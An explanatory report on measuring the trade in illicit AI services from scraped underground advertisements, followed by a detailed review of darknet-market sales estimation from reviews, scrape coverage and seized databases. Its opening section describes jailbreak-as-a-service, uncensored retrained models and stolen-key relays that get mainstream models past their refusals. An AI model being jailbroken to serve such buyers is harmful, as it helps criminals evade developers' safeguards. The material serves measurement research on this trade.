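# Measuring illicit AI services from scraped underground advertisements

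## What is sold, where it is advertised and what a scrape records

Illicit AI services sell access to an AI model on terms that its developer forbids, or access to a model that will readily help with crime. Sellers began advertising them in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, on the forums, chat channels and anonymous markets where others already sold malware and stolen data. Nobody publishes sales figures for this trade, but anyone who can reach the pages can read the advertisements. Researchers study these advertisements with a method developed for online drug markets. One program saves a dated copy (a scrape) of the public pages of a market or forum. A second program then extracts the prices, sellers' names and customer reviews from each listing, which is an advertisement for one product or service.

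Scraping underground advertisements is an established research method. Cuevas, Miedema and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement by Proxy*, counted more than 60 papers since 2013 that drew on anonymous markets or their forums. But sellers of AI services often misdescribe what they are selling, which creates a problem before any counting begins.

### Jailbreaks, uncensored models and resold access

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer such requests anyway. A jailbreak service sells access to a mainstream model that the seller claims to have jailbroken.

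In *Hype vs. Reality* (August 2023), Sancho and Ciancaglini, two researchers at the security company Trend Micro, predicted that criminals would sell one another a ChatGPT interface with the jailbreak already in place, perhaps with an anonymous account and a VPN, which hides the user's network address. In *Back to the Hype* (2024), they described a new trend "that we refer to as 'jailbreak-as-a-service'", which suggests they coined the term. The package they found consisted of an anonymous connection to a legitimate model, usually ChatGPT, a promise of privacy, and a jailbreak prompt that the seller kept up to date. The updates make this a service, because developers keep blocking known jailbreaks and a prompt bought once would soon stop working.

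The sellers of EscapeGPT and LoopGPT openly advertised only a working jailbreak of OpenAI's models. The seller of BlackhatGPT presented it as a new criminal model and published demonstration videos. When Ciancaglini and Sancho connected to an address visible in one of the videos, they found an interface that sent a jailbreak prompt to OpenAI. Barcelona's *Cybercriminal abuse of generative AI on the rise* reported that by July 2024 Trend Micro believed many of the "unfiltered" chatbots on Telegram were front ends of the same kind, even where the sellers did not mention it.

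*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a study that found 14 malicious AI services for sale in 2023, defines an uncensored model as one that freely generates any content, however harmful, with no intentional filtering. Such a model needs no jailbreak. Uncensored models exist because some developers publish their models for download, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy outside the developer's control or retrain it until it stops refusing. Lin and colleagues traced services on sale to uncensored models including Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, a variant of a model that Meta had released. Because the download is free, sellers of uncensored access are in effect charging for the hosting, the interface and the anonymity.

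Sellers can charge little for uncensored models that are available for free, and those models have been weaker than the commercial ones. Sellers therefore have an incentive to advertise an uncensored model and deliver a jailbroken mainstream one. The operator of Xanthorox asked $300 a month for an uncensored model that supposedly ran on local machines. Ciancaglini and Sancho examined the service in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* and concluded that it very probably passed requests to one or more mainstream models, from providers such as Google. They judged that jailbreak-as-a-service was still the dominant product at the end of 2025. A researcher who sorts listings into "jailbreak" and "uncensored" by their text is therefore classifying sellers' claims, and needs a test purchase or some technical evidence to establish what they deliver.

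Resold access is access to the ordinary model, refusals included, at a lower price or in a place where the developer does not sell it. Software reaches a model through an API, a channel for automated requests, and identifies itself with an API key, a secret string used to bill the key's owner. Resellers offer keys, prepaid credit, logins to chatbot accounts, or a relay, which forwards customers' requests through accounts or keys that the reseller controls. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, found an active trade in chatbot accounts on cybercrime forums, where many users had hit their usage limits and wanted a cheap premium account.

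Many buyers of resold access have no criminal purpose. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial APIs, gives two reasons for the demand: developers block some regions, and they set prices with companies in mind, which students and individual researchers struggle to pay. It also notes that official terms forbid the resale of keys. Some of the stock is stolen. Sugue (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that thieves pool stolen keys behind a single gateway and rent them out for about $60 a month. A buyer can seldom tell from the listing alone whether a key is stolen or shared.

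The products also overlap. A forum user who tried Evil-GPT, which cost $10, reported that it needed an OpenAI key. Sancho and Ciancaglini suspected that several better-known services of 2023 combined jailbreak prompts with stolen accounts. One listing may therefore belong to two trades, and adding separate estimates for the two would count it twice.

### The venues and their public fields

A darknet market is a shopping site that visitors reach through Tor, software that conceals where both the visitor and the site are. As on eBay, many independent sellers post listings. The operator typically holds each payment in escrow until the buyer confirms delivery or a deadline passes, then releases it to the seller. The buyer can then leave a review. A listing page shows a title, a description, the seller's name, a price and, on some markets, a running total of sales. One page on AlphaBay, which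 was among the largest of these markets until police closed it in 2017, showed a total of 2,314. Reviews are dated but contain little information about their authors. Hansa, which police seized the same year, displayed only the first and last characters of a reviewer's name.

The rest of the data is in the market's own back-end database. According to Cuevas and colleagues, the operator can see orders, money transfers, orders that sellers declined or refunded, and listings that sellers have hidden from public view. Researchers normally see such a database only after a police seizure.

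Hacking forums have a looser structure. Each site is divided into boards, which contain threads of posts in chronological order. A seller's listing is usually the first post in a thread, with the price in the text or in a screenshot. Every post has a date and a username, and the seller's profile often shows when the account was opened and how many posts it has made, which helps to distinguish established traders from new accounts. Replies take the place of reviews, but they are a poor substitute because forums generally let people comment without having bought anything, and many listings get no comments. Lin and colleagues found feedback on 10 of the 25 listings they studied. Buyers and sellers bargain in private messages.

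On Telegram, a messaging service, the owner of a channel posts and subscribers read. Discord groups its chat rooms into servers, many of which require an invitation. Messages on both services are dated, and any price the seller gives is in the text. The owner of a channel or server decides whether customers can reply in public, and can delete complaints or the whole advertisement without leaving a trace for later visitors.

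Lin and colleagues report that a customer typically finds a listing on a market or forum, follows a link to the seller's own web storefront and pays there. Three of the services in their study used web platforms that process cryptocurrency payments. Even a perfect scrape of the forum would not record purchases made on the sellers' sites.

| Venue | Price | Posting date | Seller | Reviews | Sales count |
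|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darknet market | In its own field | Often missing | Market username | Dated, from buyers | On some markets |
| Hacking forum | In free text | On every post | Username and profile | Replies, from buyers or others | None |
| Telegram or Discord | In free text | On every message | Channel or username | Only if the owner permits replies | None beyond sellers' claims |
| Web storefront | On the product page | Usually missing | Brand name | At the seller's discretion | Rare |

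No venue routinely publishes what each customer paid, how many orders were refunded, or whether the seller delivered. Bitcoin payments are a partial exception because transfers are public. Anyone who can link an address to a seller can add up the payments it received, but a listing doesn't have to show the address.

### Price, volume and demand

Price is the amount of money for one unit of a product. Volume is the number of units sold in a given period. Demand is the quantity that buyers would purchase at each possible price. Reports on underground AI often confuse the three, treating a high price, many listings or a busy thread as a sign of a "booming" market.

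Price is the easiest of these to observe, but prices are hard to compare because sellers use different units. In 2023, services charged by the month, by the message, as a single payment, or in the internal token of a hacking forum. FreedomGPT charged $10 for 100 messages, or 10 cents each, and DarkGPT charged $0.78 for 50, or about 1.6 cents each. A $90 monthly subscription would match FreedomGPT's rate only for a customer who sent 900 messages a month, and a scrape doesn't record how many messages customers send.

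Asking prices for the same name also vary by venue. Sancho and Ciancaglini saw FraudGPT on Telegram for $90 a month, while DarkOwl's *How Cyber Criminals Exploit AI Large Language Models like ChatGPT* describes an advertisement on a payment-card fraud forum at $200 a month or $1,700 a year (about $142 a month). The gap could be due to resellers' markups, unrelated sellers using the same name, or sellers who never had a product. An average of these figures would describe asking prices, which buyers may not have paid.

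Most sales volume can't be observed, and sellers have an incentive to exaggerate it. The Telegram advertisements that preceded FraudGPT claimed more than 3,000 successful users at $90 a month. If that claim were true and every user still subscribed, revenue would be at least $270,000 a month. Sancho and Ciancaglini found no concrete proof that the services offered on that channel worked at all.

Posts can reveal demand even where no sale takes place. Hughes and colleagues found a large volume of forum requests for free access to WormGPT and similar tools, but it is unclear from these posts how many of the people asking would have paid $90, or even $9. Sales can understate demand, because a seller who loses an account or runs out of working keys will sell little however many customers are waiting.

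Revenue ties price and volume together. For a period with n sales,

R = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ

where R is revenue, p₁ is the price per unit that the buyer paid in the first sale, q₁ is the number of units in that sale, and so on up to the last. An advertisement supplies none of these terms directly. It supplies an asking price, which can stand in for the p's if buyers pay what sellers ask. The quantities, and n itself, have to come from somewhere else: a sales counter where the market displays one, or, more often, the review proxy, which treats each customer review as one sale.

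A made-up example shows how far an estimate based on reviews can be from actual revenue. Suppose a seller asks $90 a month. One customer pays $90 for a month. Another bargains in private and gets three months for $200, so q is 3 and p is about $67. A third gets a free copy because the seller hopes for a good review. Revenue is $290. If the first and third customers post reviews, a researcher who multiplies the number of reviews by the asking price gets $180. If only the third posts one, the researcher gets $90, even though that customer paid nothing.

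Some sellers give away free copies. Lin and colleagues asked every seller for one before offering to pay, and obtained two of their nine samples that way. On darknet markets, Cuevas and colleagues treat the number of reviews as a lower bound on the number of sales, because some buyers never write one. That bound is much less reliable on a forum, where a favourable comment may come from someone who paid nothing. Subscriptions can instead make reviews undercount sales, because a customer who renews for a year will probably still write only one review.

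### Posting, scraping and sale dates

The identity must also cover a set period, and the available dates do not always fit one. A seller posts a listing on one date, a scraper copies it on another, and a customer buys on a third. Researchers control only the scrape date, and even that can be imprecise. Cuevas and colleagues limited their program to about 12 page requests a minute, to avoid detection and limit the load on the market's servers. At that rate, a full day yields about 17,000 pages. Their sessions lasted from a few minutes to a few days, during which sellers could change prices or remove listings.

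Market pages often don't show when a listing was posted. Cuevas and colleagues compared their Hansa data with another researcher's scrape from December 2016, a month in which they had not scraped the market themselves. They could discard later reviews because each review had a date, but they left out 27,145 undated listings because they could not tell whether those had existed at the time. A researcher with repeated scrapes can place the posting date between the first scrape that contains the listing and the one before it, provided that the earlier scrape did not miss the page.

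Sale dates are the hardest to recover. A review's date approximates the sale date, but it is late by however long the buyer took to write the review, and Hansa gave edited reviews a new date. The researcher also needs the price on the date of sale. If a customer bought in March at $100 and the only scrape, from April, shows $120, the estimate for that sale is 20% too high even though the researcher copied the page correctly.

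Forum posts have exact dates, but old listings stay up. By March 2024, 24 of the 25 listings that Lin and colleagues had collected were still up, while only four of the nine services they had obtained still worked. On Telegram, advertisements can disappear within weeks. One channel began advertising an unnamed AI service on 22 July 2023, and by 27 July the sellers were offering FraudGPT, DarkBARD and DarkBERT by name. In August, Sancho and Ciancaglini found that the original offers had all gone, so a researcher who first copied the channel in September would have found no sign of them.

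## Silk Road and its successors: turning reviews into sales estimates

Silk Road, the first successful darknet market, opened in February 2011. Each product page showed its reviews and their ages, and the market required buyers to leave a review when they released their payment to the seller. Christin (2012), in *Traveling the Silk Road*, therefore counted each review as one sale. Most later estimates of darknet sales also use reviews as a proxy.

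Christin first saved almost the whole site on 29 November 2011, which took about 48 hours. From 3 February to 24 July 2012 he tried to scrape it every day. His program skipped pages that had not changed since the previous run, and an average scrape took about 14 hours. He lost eight days in April when his equipment stopped by accident, and eight more in July after the program's login cookie was accidentally deleted. Another gap began on 7 March, when the market's operators replaced each product's reviews with 20 undated reviews for each seller, which were useless for counting sales. The operators restored the old pages five days later, after buyers protested that they needed reviews of individual products.

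Silk Road showed the age of each review in minutes, hours, days or months. Christin could date a recent review to within a day, but his date for an older one could be wrong by up to 29 days, so he averaged sales over a moving 29-day window. For each product, he multiplied the number of reviews in the window by the product's average price over the same days. He then added up the results for all products and divided by 29 to get average daily sales. His scrapes contained 24,385 products and 184,804 reviews, and he estimated sales of about $1.22 million a month. Using the market's commission rates, he calculated that the operators earned about $92,000 of that.

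Christin considered the total a likely lower bound because a buyer who ordered ten units usually left one review, and sellers could hide listings from everyone except customers who had the address. Fake reviews by sellers would inflate the total, although Christin thought, from casual observation, that few sellers wrote them. Sales could also be counted twice. Some buyers paid before delivery, left a review at once and replaced it when the goods arrived, so a program that collected new reviews every day could record two sales. About 11% of the reviews mentioned early payment. Christin kept daily snapshots as well as a running collection, which gave him lower and upper bounds on the number of reviews.

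### From saved pages to dated reviews

Soska and Christin (2015), in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, scraped 35 markets a total of 1,908 times and analysed 16 of those markets. They replaced Christin's average price with the asking price closest in time to each review.

The work starts with a crawler, a program that follows a site's links from page to page. Soska and Christin logged in to each market by hand, solved the CAPTCHA, and passed the session to their crawler. They told it which links to avoid so that it would not put goods in a cart or send messages. They aimed for one scrape every two or three days. Many markets were online 70% of the time or less, and the crawler retried failed pages for up to 24 hours.

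The next step is parsing, which extracts data from the saved pages. Each market needed its own extraction rules, and often several sets because operators kept changing the page layout. Soska and Christin saved the raw pages before parsing them, so they could fix a faulty rule and parse the pages again without losing data. They left 19 markets unparsed, mostly because sales there looked tiny or could not be estimated from reviews. On AlphaBay, for example, reviews were optional.

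Two scrapes of the same page a few days apart contain mostly the same reviews, and counting both copies of a review would count the sale twice. Soska and Christin typically treated two records as one review if the text, seller, product title and approximate date all matched. This rule can also merge separate sales. For example, it would merge two nine-day-old reviews of the same book on a Silk Road page that Christin reproduced, because both have the text "Leave feedback here", apparently the form's default wording.

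The researcher then matches each review to a listing. This is easy where reviews appear on the product page, but some markets showed them only on the seller's page. If nothing there identifies the product, the researcher can't assign the review a price or use it to estimate revenue.

Soska and Christin also had to estimate their coverage, the share of a market's reviews that their scrapes had captured. They borrowed a technique that biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose the first scrape captures M reviews. A later scrape captures n reviews that already existed at the time of the first, and m reviews appear in both. The estimated total is

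N = nM / m

Suppose one scrape of a market finds 600 reviews, a second finds 500, and 400 appear in both. The estimated total is 600 × 500 / 400, or 750 reviews, so the first scrape captured about 80% of them. This formula assumes that every review is equally likely to turn up in a scrape. If both scrapes miss the same hard-to-reach pages, the estimated total is too low and the estimated coverage is too high. Using a version of this formula for many scrapes, Soska and Christin estimated that a single scrape of Agora, a large but unreliable market, captured less than half of its reviews. On other large markets, a first scrape typically captured 60% or more, and ten or more scrapes brought coverage to around 90%.

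### The nearest price and the holding price

Suppose a hypothetical listing has 40 reviews, 30 left while the product cost $50 and 10 after the seller raised the price to $80. The nearest-price rule gives revenue of 30 × $50 + 10 × $80 = $2,300. A researcher who applies the latest price to every review gets 40 × $80 = $3,200, which is 39% too high. Christin's averaging method would come closer. If the price was $50 for 20 days of his window and $80 for nine, the average price would be about $59 and the estimate about $2,370.

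In their survey of earlier studies' methods, Cuevas and colleagues credited only Soska and Christin with correcting for price changes by using the nearest price. This rule depends on frequent scrapes, because with only one scrape the nearest price is also the latest.

Sellers who run out of stock often keep the listing, because deleting it would also delete its reviews. They raise the price to a level that nobody would pay, called a holding price, and lower it again when they restock. If the only scrape in this example recorded a holding price of $5,000, the estimate would be 40 × $5,000 = $200,000, about 87 times the correct figure. Some holding prices ran to millions of dollars, so a single one could ruin the estimate for a whole market.

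Soska and Christin first dropped every price that was zero or above $10,000. They then took the median of the remaining prices for each listing and dropped any price that was more than five times the median or less than a quarter of it. If five scrapes of the invented listing recorded $50, $50, $50, $80 and $5,000, the median is $50 and the upper limit is $250, so the filter removes only the $5,000 holding price. The researcher has to run this filter before assigning prices. Otherwise a buyer who left a review shortly after the seller ran out of stock would seem to have paid $5,000, because the nearest scrape recorded that price.

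The filter fails when most of the recorded prices are holding prices. If the five scrapes recorded $50, $50, $5,000, $5,000 and $5,000, the median is $5,000, and the filter discards the two genuine prices as too low. If there is only one scrape, at $5,000, the filter keeps that price because there is no other price to compare it with.

Before filtering, about 5% of listings had price swings so large that a holding price was the likely cause. Filtering left 1,003 of 79,512 listings with no usable price. The two authors each wrote a separate program for the whole analysis, with different filters, and did not discuss the work until both had results. Their totals differed by less than 5% on average and never by more than 10%, which is good evidence against programming mistakes. But both programs used the same saved pages and counted one review as one sale, so their agreement does little to rule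 out errors in coverage or in the review proxy.

### Sales estimates and outside checks

The last step is to add up the prices assigned to all the reviews. Soska and Christin estimated that buyers spent about $300,000 a day on Silk Road in 2013, shortly before police closed it that October. The markets that replaced it generally had combined sales of $300,000 to $500,000 a day, peaking at about $650,000. About 70% of sellers never sold more than $1,000 worth of goods, while the top 1% accounted for 51.5% of all sales.

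This concentration makes the number of listings a poor guide to a market's size. On Evolution, one of the largest markets of 2014, average daily sales per listing fell from $85.14 in early July to $19.42 in September as new sellers arrived. Multiplying September's listing count by July's average would have overestimated sales more than fourfold.

Soska and Christin checked the estimates against evidence from criminal cases and leaks, with mixed results. A ledger on the laptop of Silk Road's operator implied commissions of about $1.2 million a year, close to the $1.1 million Christin had projected. However, the operator's chat logs recorded sales of $475,000 a week in late March 2012. Soska and Christin called this consistent with the earlier study, but the figures seem to conflict. Christin had estimated commissions that month at a little over $2,200 a day, which at his average commission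 rate of 7.4% implies weekly sales of about $210,000, less than half the figure in the chats.

Soska and Christin's own estimates were more accurate. The administrator of Silk Road 2, the first market's successor, told an undercover agent in September 2014 that sales were $6 million a month, and later raised this to $8 million. That is roughly $200,000 to $250,000 a day, very close to the estimate from reviews. A leaked page from an Agora seller's account showed $3,460 of sales on one day. Soska and Christin had estimated $3,408, which is impressively close, but this comparison covers only that seller and that day.

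### Cybercrime products and resold accounts

Drugs made up most of these sales. Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018), in *Plug and Prey?*, applied the method to cybercrime products, which makes their study the closest precedent for measuring AI services. They reused Soska and Christin's data and added 16 new scrapes of AlphaBay, for a total of eight markets between 2011 and 2017. They kept the 44,060 listings that an existing classifier had labelled "digital goods" or "miscellaneous", about 19% of the total.

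To sort these further, they labelled 1,500 listings by hand, added examples of rare products, and trained a program on the words in the titles and descriptions. The program correctly identified an average of 76% of the listings in each category, with 80% for resold accounts and 71% for malware. Some sellers added unrelated keywords to attract searches, and others bundled several products in one listing.

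The study estimated that the cybercrime listings had brought in at least $15 million, with more than $8 million from tools and services for other criminals and nearly $7 million from goods for ordinary consumers. Cash-out products, such as stolen card numbers and access to bank accounts, accounted for more than nine-tenths of the $8 million. The table shows a few of the categories. Its last column gives the average price that the method assigned to a sale, calculated as estimated revenue divided by the number of reviews.

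| Category | Listings | Reviews | Estimated revenue | Revenue per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-out | 12,125 | 236,566 | $7,864,318 | $33 |
| Guides and tutorials | 5,049 | 57,361 | $2,620,635 | $46 |
| Resold accounts | 3,759 | 75,469 | $598,491 | $8 |
| Malware | 310 | 2,446 | $57,598 | $24 |

Resold accounts are the category most similar to the chatbot logins sold today. The best-selling listings offered logins for pornography sites or bundles of two to ten Netflix or Spotify accounts. Van Wegberg and colleagues suggested that one person might want ten Netflix accounts because stolen ones soon stop working. Resold accounts had more reviews than guides but less than a quarter of their revenue, so which category ranks higher depends on whether they are ranked by number of sales or by revenue.

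The holding-price filter also missed some cases. The researchers checked listings priced above $5,000 by hand and found 12 that had received 118 reviews at holding prices. They took the real price of one from a buyer's comment, "good product for $10", and removed the other 11. Counting those 118 reviews at the holding prices would have added more than $590,000, about ten times the revenue of the whole malware category.

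Some sellers of stolen cards did the opposite, setting the price at zero and putting the real prices in the shipping options, possibly to avoid the market's commission. Van Wegberg and colleagues could not tell from the scrapes which option a buyer had chosen, so they left these sales out. They also warned that darknet markets are poorly suited to subscriptions, which sellers may prefer to offer elsewhere. Many AI services charge by the month, so a study limited to these markets could miss much of the trade.

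AlphaBay, which Soska and Christin had excluded because its reviews were optional, accounted for a little under half of the revenue in the sample. Sales of all goods on AlphaBay, including drugs, came to about $223 million when estimated from the scrapes. US authorities used Bitcoin payments to estimate deposits at about $450 million. Van Wegberg and colleagues thought the official figure was slightly too high because some transfers may have been counted twice, but they accepted that they had scraped too rarely in mid-2016 and had probably missed many sales. For Hansa, Cuevas and colleagues had the market's own records, which showed $50.1 million in sales, compared with $13.1 million estimated from scrapes.

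### Inferring demand from a change in the law

A sales estimate describes what buyers did under the prices and conditions of the time. To learn about demand, a researcher needs to see how buying changes when those conditions change, for example after an outside event on a known date. For AI access, that event might be a developer blocking a country or withdrawing a free plan, provided that someone had been scraping the resellers' listings for long enough beforehand.

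In *Effect of restricting the legal supply of prescription opioids*, Martin, Cunliffe and colleagues (2018) studied whether people who had lost their legal supply of hydrocodone turned to darknet markets. On 6 October 2014 the US Drug Enforcement Administration moved medicines containing hydrocodone, then the country's most commonly prescribed opioid painkillers, into a stricter legal class. Patients could no longer get refills without a new prescription, and legal use fell. *Effects of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pain Management Practices*, a study of older breast cancer patients, found that the share using hydrocodone dropped from about 55% to nearly 40%.

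The researchers scraped 31 markets, typically once every two weeks, between September 2013 and July 2016. From each listing they took the type of drug, the country the seller shipped from, and the number of reviews in the previous 30 days. Prices and quantities varied too much between markets to use, so they measured each drug's share of sales and did not estimate revenue. An earlier estimate suggested that about 71% of darknet purchases led to a review. If that rate is the same for every drug, missing reviews don't affect the shares, because they reduce each drug's sales and total sales in the same proportion.

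Their method, an interrupted time series, compares the trend in a measurement before an event with the trend afterwards. The equation for each drug and region is

P = β₀ + (β₁ + β₂X)T + ε

where P is the drug's percentage of sales, T is the number of days since the study began, and X is 0 before the legal change and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before the change, β₂ is the amount by which the trend then shifts, and ε is the variation that the model leaves unexplained. Setting β₂ to zero for the later dates gives an estimate of what would have happened without the change.

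By July 2016, prescription opioids made up 13.7% of drug sales by US sellers (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 16.0%). Martin and colleagues estimated that the figure would have been 6.7% (3.7% to 9.6%) without the legal change. After the change, the opioids' share grew by 3.9 percentage points a year among US sellers. There was no significant trend in their share among sellers elsewhere, or in the US shares of prescription sedatives, steroids or stimulants. Fentanyl, a much stronger drug, rose from the least purchased of four common prescription opioids to the second most purchased.

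Sales rose first, then the number of listings with recent reviews, and finally the total number of listings. This order suggests that buyers started the trend. If sellers had started it by advertising more opioids, listings should have risen first.

The estimate of 6.7% is less secure than it looks. The gap between 6.7% and 13.7% is exactly 7.0 points, which is what growth of 3.9 points a year adds up to over the 651 days between the legal change and the end of the study. The equation would make 3.9 the shift in the trend, but the results table seems to give the whole trend after the change. For sedatives, for example, it gives 4.5 points a year before the change and 0.8 after it. If the second figure were an addition to the first, their share would have risen by about 14 points during the study, but it stayed between 7.5% and 11%. On this reading, the 6.7% assumes that the opioids' share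 would have stopped growing in October 2014. If it had kept growing at its earlier estimated rate of 2.4 points a year, it would have reached about 11% anyway, and the legal change would account for less than 3 points. A difference of that size could easily be chance, because the earlier trend has a standard error of 4.0 points. The contrast with sellers outside the US is stronger evidence than the apparent doubling.

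The method also assumes that nothing else changed the trend around the same time. In November 2014, a month after the new rule, police closed Silk Road 2 and several smaller markets. Sellers outside the US are a useful comparison only if the closures affected them and US sellers in the same way. Martin and colleagues acknowledged they could not rule out other causes, though they knew of no other policy introduced as widely.

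Some of the new prescription opioid sales may also have gone to heroin users who switched drugs on the same markets. Illegal opioids such as heroin had been gaining share among US sellers before October 2014, and afterwards they lost 4.2 points a year. The study's abstract reports no significant change for them, but the results table marks both trends as significant at the 5% level. The loss is about as large as the gain in prescription opioids, a category that includes fentanyl. Reviews don't show what a buyer had been taking before, so they can't be used to confirm that buyers switched.

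## Hansa: the estimates checked against a seized database

On 20 June 2017 Dutch police secretly took over Hansa, ran it for a month, then closed it and kept its back-end database. Cuevas and colleagues had been scraping the market since October 2015, and they compared their scrapes with the police data with the approval of Dutch prosecutors. Nobody had previously measured the coverage of darknet scrapes against a market's own records.

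Three of the team's 17 scrapes failed because the login cookies stopped working. Of the other 14, ten were made between 8 October 2015 and 17 January 2016, when Hansa was selling about $2,000 of goods a day, and two more in April and June 2016. The team then stopped for 13 months because Hansa was growing slowly and AlphaBay was far larger. The last two scrapes, on 7 and 14 July 2017, are the only ones from Hansa's busiest year, and the police were already running the market when they were made. AlphaBay had gone offline on 5 July, and its customers were moving to Hansa. Krebs on Security (2017) quoted Rob Wainwright, the head of Europol, as saying that the number of users had risen eightfold.

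### The seized database

Hansa numbered its records in sequence, so subtracting the count of surviving records from the highest record number gives the number deleted. Listings and reviews were about 99% complete. Hansa automatically deleted old orders, so only 312,128 of 589,038 survived, many of them in backups that the administrators had kept. The order data were nearly complete for some weeks and missing altogether for others.

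Cuevas and colleagues therefore calculated actual revenue mainly from the table of money transfers, which was about 98% complete. That table began on 28 January 2016, so they used the order table for earlier sales. They excluded orders that sellers had declined or refunded. They also excluded transfers between the market's own wallets, because including them would have counted some payments twice.

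*Risky Business?* (Van de Laarschot and van Wegberg, 2021), a study of sellers' security habits, used the same database to estimate that Hansa had sold over $33 million worth of goods by 20 June 2017. The study left out the month of police control and used reviews to reconstruct about 64% of the orders. That made sense for its purpose, but its total can't be used to test the review proxy, because a deleted order without a review would stay missing. The $50.1 million that Cuevas and colleagues calculated includes the month of police control. It is unclear how much of the $17 million difference comes from that month and how much from the change of method.

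### Coverage and collection loss

Cuevas and colleagues define coverage as the percentage of objects in the database, up to the date of a scrape, that they could match to the scraped pages:

coverage = (objects in both the scrapes and the database) / (objects in the database) × 100

They calculated this separately for listings, reviews and active sellers. Listings were easy to match because each had a number that appeared in both its web address and the database. Reviews matched if they had the same date, buyer's name, seller's name and text.

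Collection loss is everything the public pages showed between two dates that the scrapes did not capture. The paper measures it as 100% minus coverage.

| | Average coverage of one scrape | Coverage of all 14 combined | Collection loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listings | 56.61% | 50.83% | 49.17% |
| Reviews | 62.66% | 59.49% | 40.51% |
| Sellers | 74.71% | 73.93% | 26.07% |

The 14 scrapes together cover a smaller share of the database than the average scrape does because the database grew. The average gives equal weight to the early scrapes, made when Hansa was small and easy to copy, while the combined figure compares all the scrapes with everything created by mid-July 2017. Between mid-2016 and mid-2017, listings rose from 28,700 to 112,800 and reviews from 20,100 to 233,600. Sellers had also deleted or hidden many listings during the 13 months without a scrape.

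Even the combined figure excludes reviews posted after the final scrape. About 24,000 of the database's 258,184 reviews were posted then, in Hansa's last few days. With those included, coverage was about 54%.

The number of reviews in the scrapes is also uncertain. In a comparison with earlier studies, Cuevas and colleagues count 186,893 scraped reviews by 7 July 2017, but they matched only 139,271 to the database. The paper doesn't reconcile the two counts. Some of the unmatched reviews may be edited reviews that the program counted twice, but if most were genuine reviews that failed to match, coverage was considerably better than 59%.

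The half of the listings that the scrapes captured was not a random sample. Captured listings had a median price of $30, compared with $66.48 for missed ones. They also had a median of 637 views, compared with about 233, and more than twice as many reviews on average. These differences are large, which statistical significance alone would not show, because even a trivial difference would be significant with over 60,000 listings in each group. They also affect revenue estimates, since the scrapes captured about 54% of all reviews but only 48% of the revenue that the method would have assigned to a complete set.

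Sellers had hidden about 20% of the missed listings, compared with 5% of the captured ones. A crawler that follows links will not find hidden listings, but one that tries listing numbers in order may. Dittus, Wright and Graham (2017), in *Platform Criminalism*, found hidden listings this way on three of the four markets they scraped.

Coverage also varied by product. The scrapes captured about 77% of listings for digital goods, compared with an average of 46% across categories and about 35% for cannabis. This is encouraging for measuring sales of AI access, which would fall under digital goods, but buyers of digital goods are less likely to leave reviews.

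Stinenbosch (2019), in *Measuring Darknet Markets*, tested the review proxy on the database of an unnamed seized market, almost certainly Hansa, since the same share of orders, 53%, had survived. Buyers had reviewed 71% of the orders he analysed. The average review rate per listing was 80% for drugs, 57% for digital goods and 51% for guides and tutorials.

These differences distort comparisons when a researcher corrects every category by the same rate. Suppose a drug listing and a digital listing each have 100 orders, and their buyers leave 80 and 57 reviews. Dividing both by 0.71 gives about 113 orders for the drug and 80 for the digital product, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that the drug had about 40% more orders. Rates varied less between types of drug. Opioids and sedatives had rates of 80% to 81%, which supports the assumption Martin and colleagues made when comparing these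 drugs' shares of sales. Steroids had a lower rate, 72%.

### Inference loss and the revenue gap

Inference loss is the error that remains even with perfect scrapes, because researchers have to infer sales from reviews and listing prices. Cuevas and colleagues measured it by running the usual calculation twice, first on their own scrapes and then on all the reviews and listings in the database, as if they had captured every page.

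The real scrapes gave a sales estimate of $13.1 million. Perfect scrapes would have given $27.4 million, and actual sales were $50.1 million. The real scrapes therefore found 48% of the sales that perfect scrapes would have found, which in turn were 55% of actual sales. Overall, the real scrapes found 26% of actual sales, so a researcher would have had to multiply the estimate by 3.8 to correct it.

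Earlier comparisons with other people's scrapes had not revealed such a large error. The eighth OnionScan report, which used a crawl from December 2016, estimated that Hansa had sold just over $3 million of goods since September 2015. Cuevas and colleagues got $2.9 million for the same period and called the overall match with earlier work reassuring. But they had 64,123 reviews averaging about $45 each, while OnionScan had 43,841 averaging about $68. The totals agreed only because these two differences cancelled out. Both studies would also have missed any sale without a review.

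Cuevas and colleagues broke the loss down further for March 2017, when the database had complete orders and the rush from AlphaBay had not yet begun. They calculated revenue in five ways, each removing one source of error.

| Calculation for March 2017 | Revenue | Share of actual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped reviews, at the listing price | $1,179,993 | 30.6% |
| All reviews in the database | $2,548,941 | 66.1% |
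| All orders, counting one item each | $3,358,041 | 87.1% |
| All orders, counting every item | $3,711,904 | 96.3% |
| Full amount paid, including shipping | $3,853,339 | 100% |

Missing pages account for the largest step, $1.37 million. The timing of the scrapes probably made this problem worse. The team did not scrape Hansa between June 2016 and July 2017, so they could find reviews from March 2017 only on pages that were still public four months later. The nearest price they had recorded was usually also four months away.

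Orders without reviews account for another $809,000. Here better scraping would not help, unless the market displays a sales count.

Orders for several items add $354,000. Stinenbosch found that 91% of orders were for a single item, but the rest matter because some buyers ordered large quantities. When he multiplied each listing's median price by the true number of items sold, the result explained 99.9% of the variation in sellers' revenue, compared with about 80% when he used the number of reviews. He suggested that researchers could get quantities by watching the stock levels that some markets display, but he took the quantities in his test from the database, so it doesn't show how well stock levels would work in practice. Another problem is that some listings offer several sizes at different prices. In *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?*, Cuevas and Christin (2024)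 faced this problem on Nemesis, a newer market, and tried using the lowest, mean and median prices. An AI service that offers monthly and yearly plans in one listing would create the same problem.

Shipping adds the last $141,000. This loss should be close to zero for AI services, since there is nothing to post.

For March, the multiplier is 3.3 instead of 3.8. Most of the difference comes from inference loss. Perfect scrapes would have captured 66% of March's revenue but only 55% of the revenue over the whole time Hansa operated. One likely reason is the rush of orders in July 2017. Stinenbosch found that buyers took an average of 7.3 days to leave a review, so many of the last customers would not have written one before the police closed the market.

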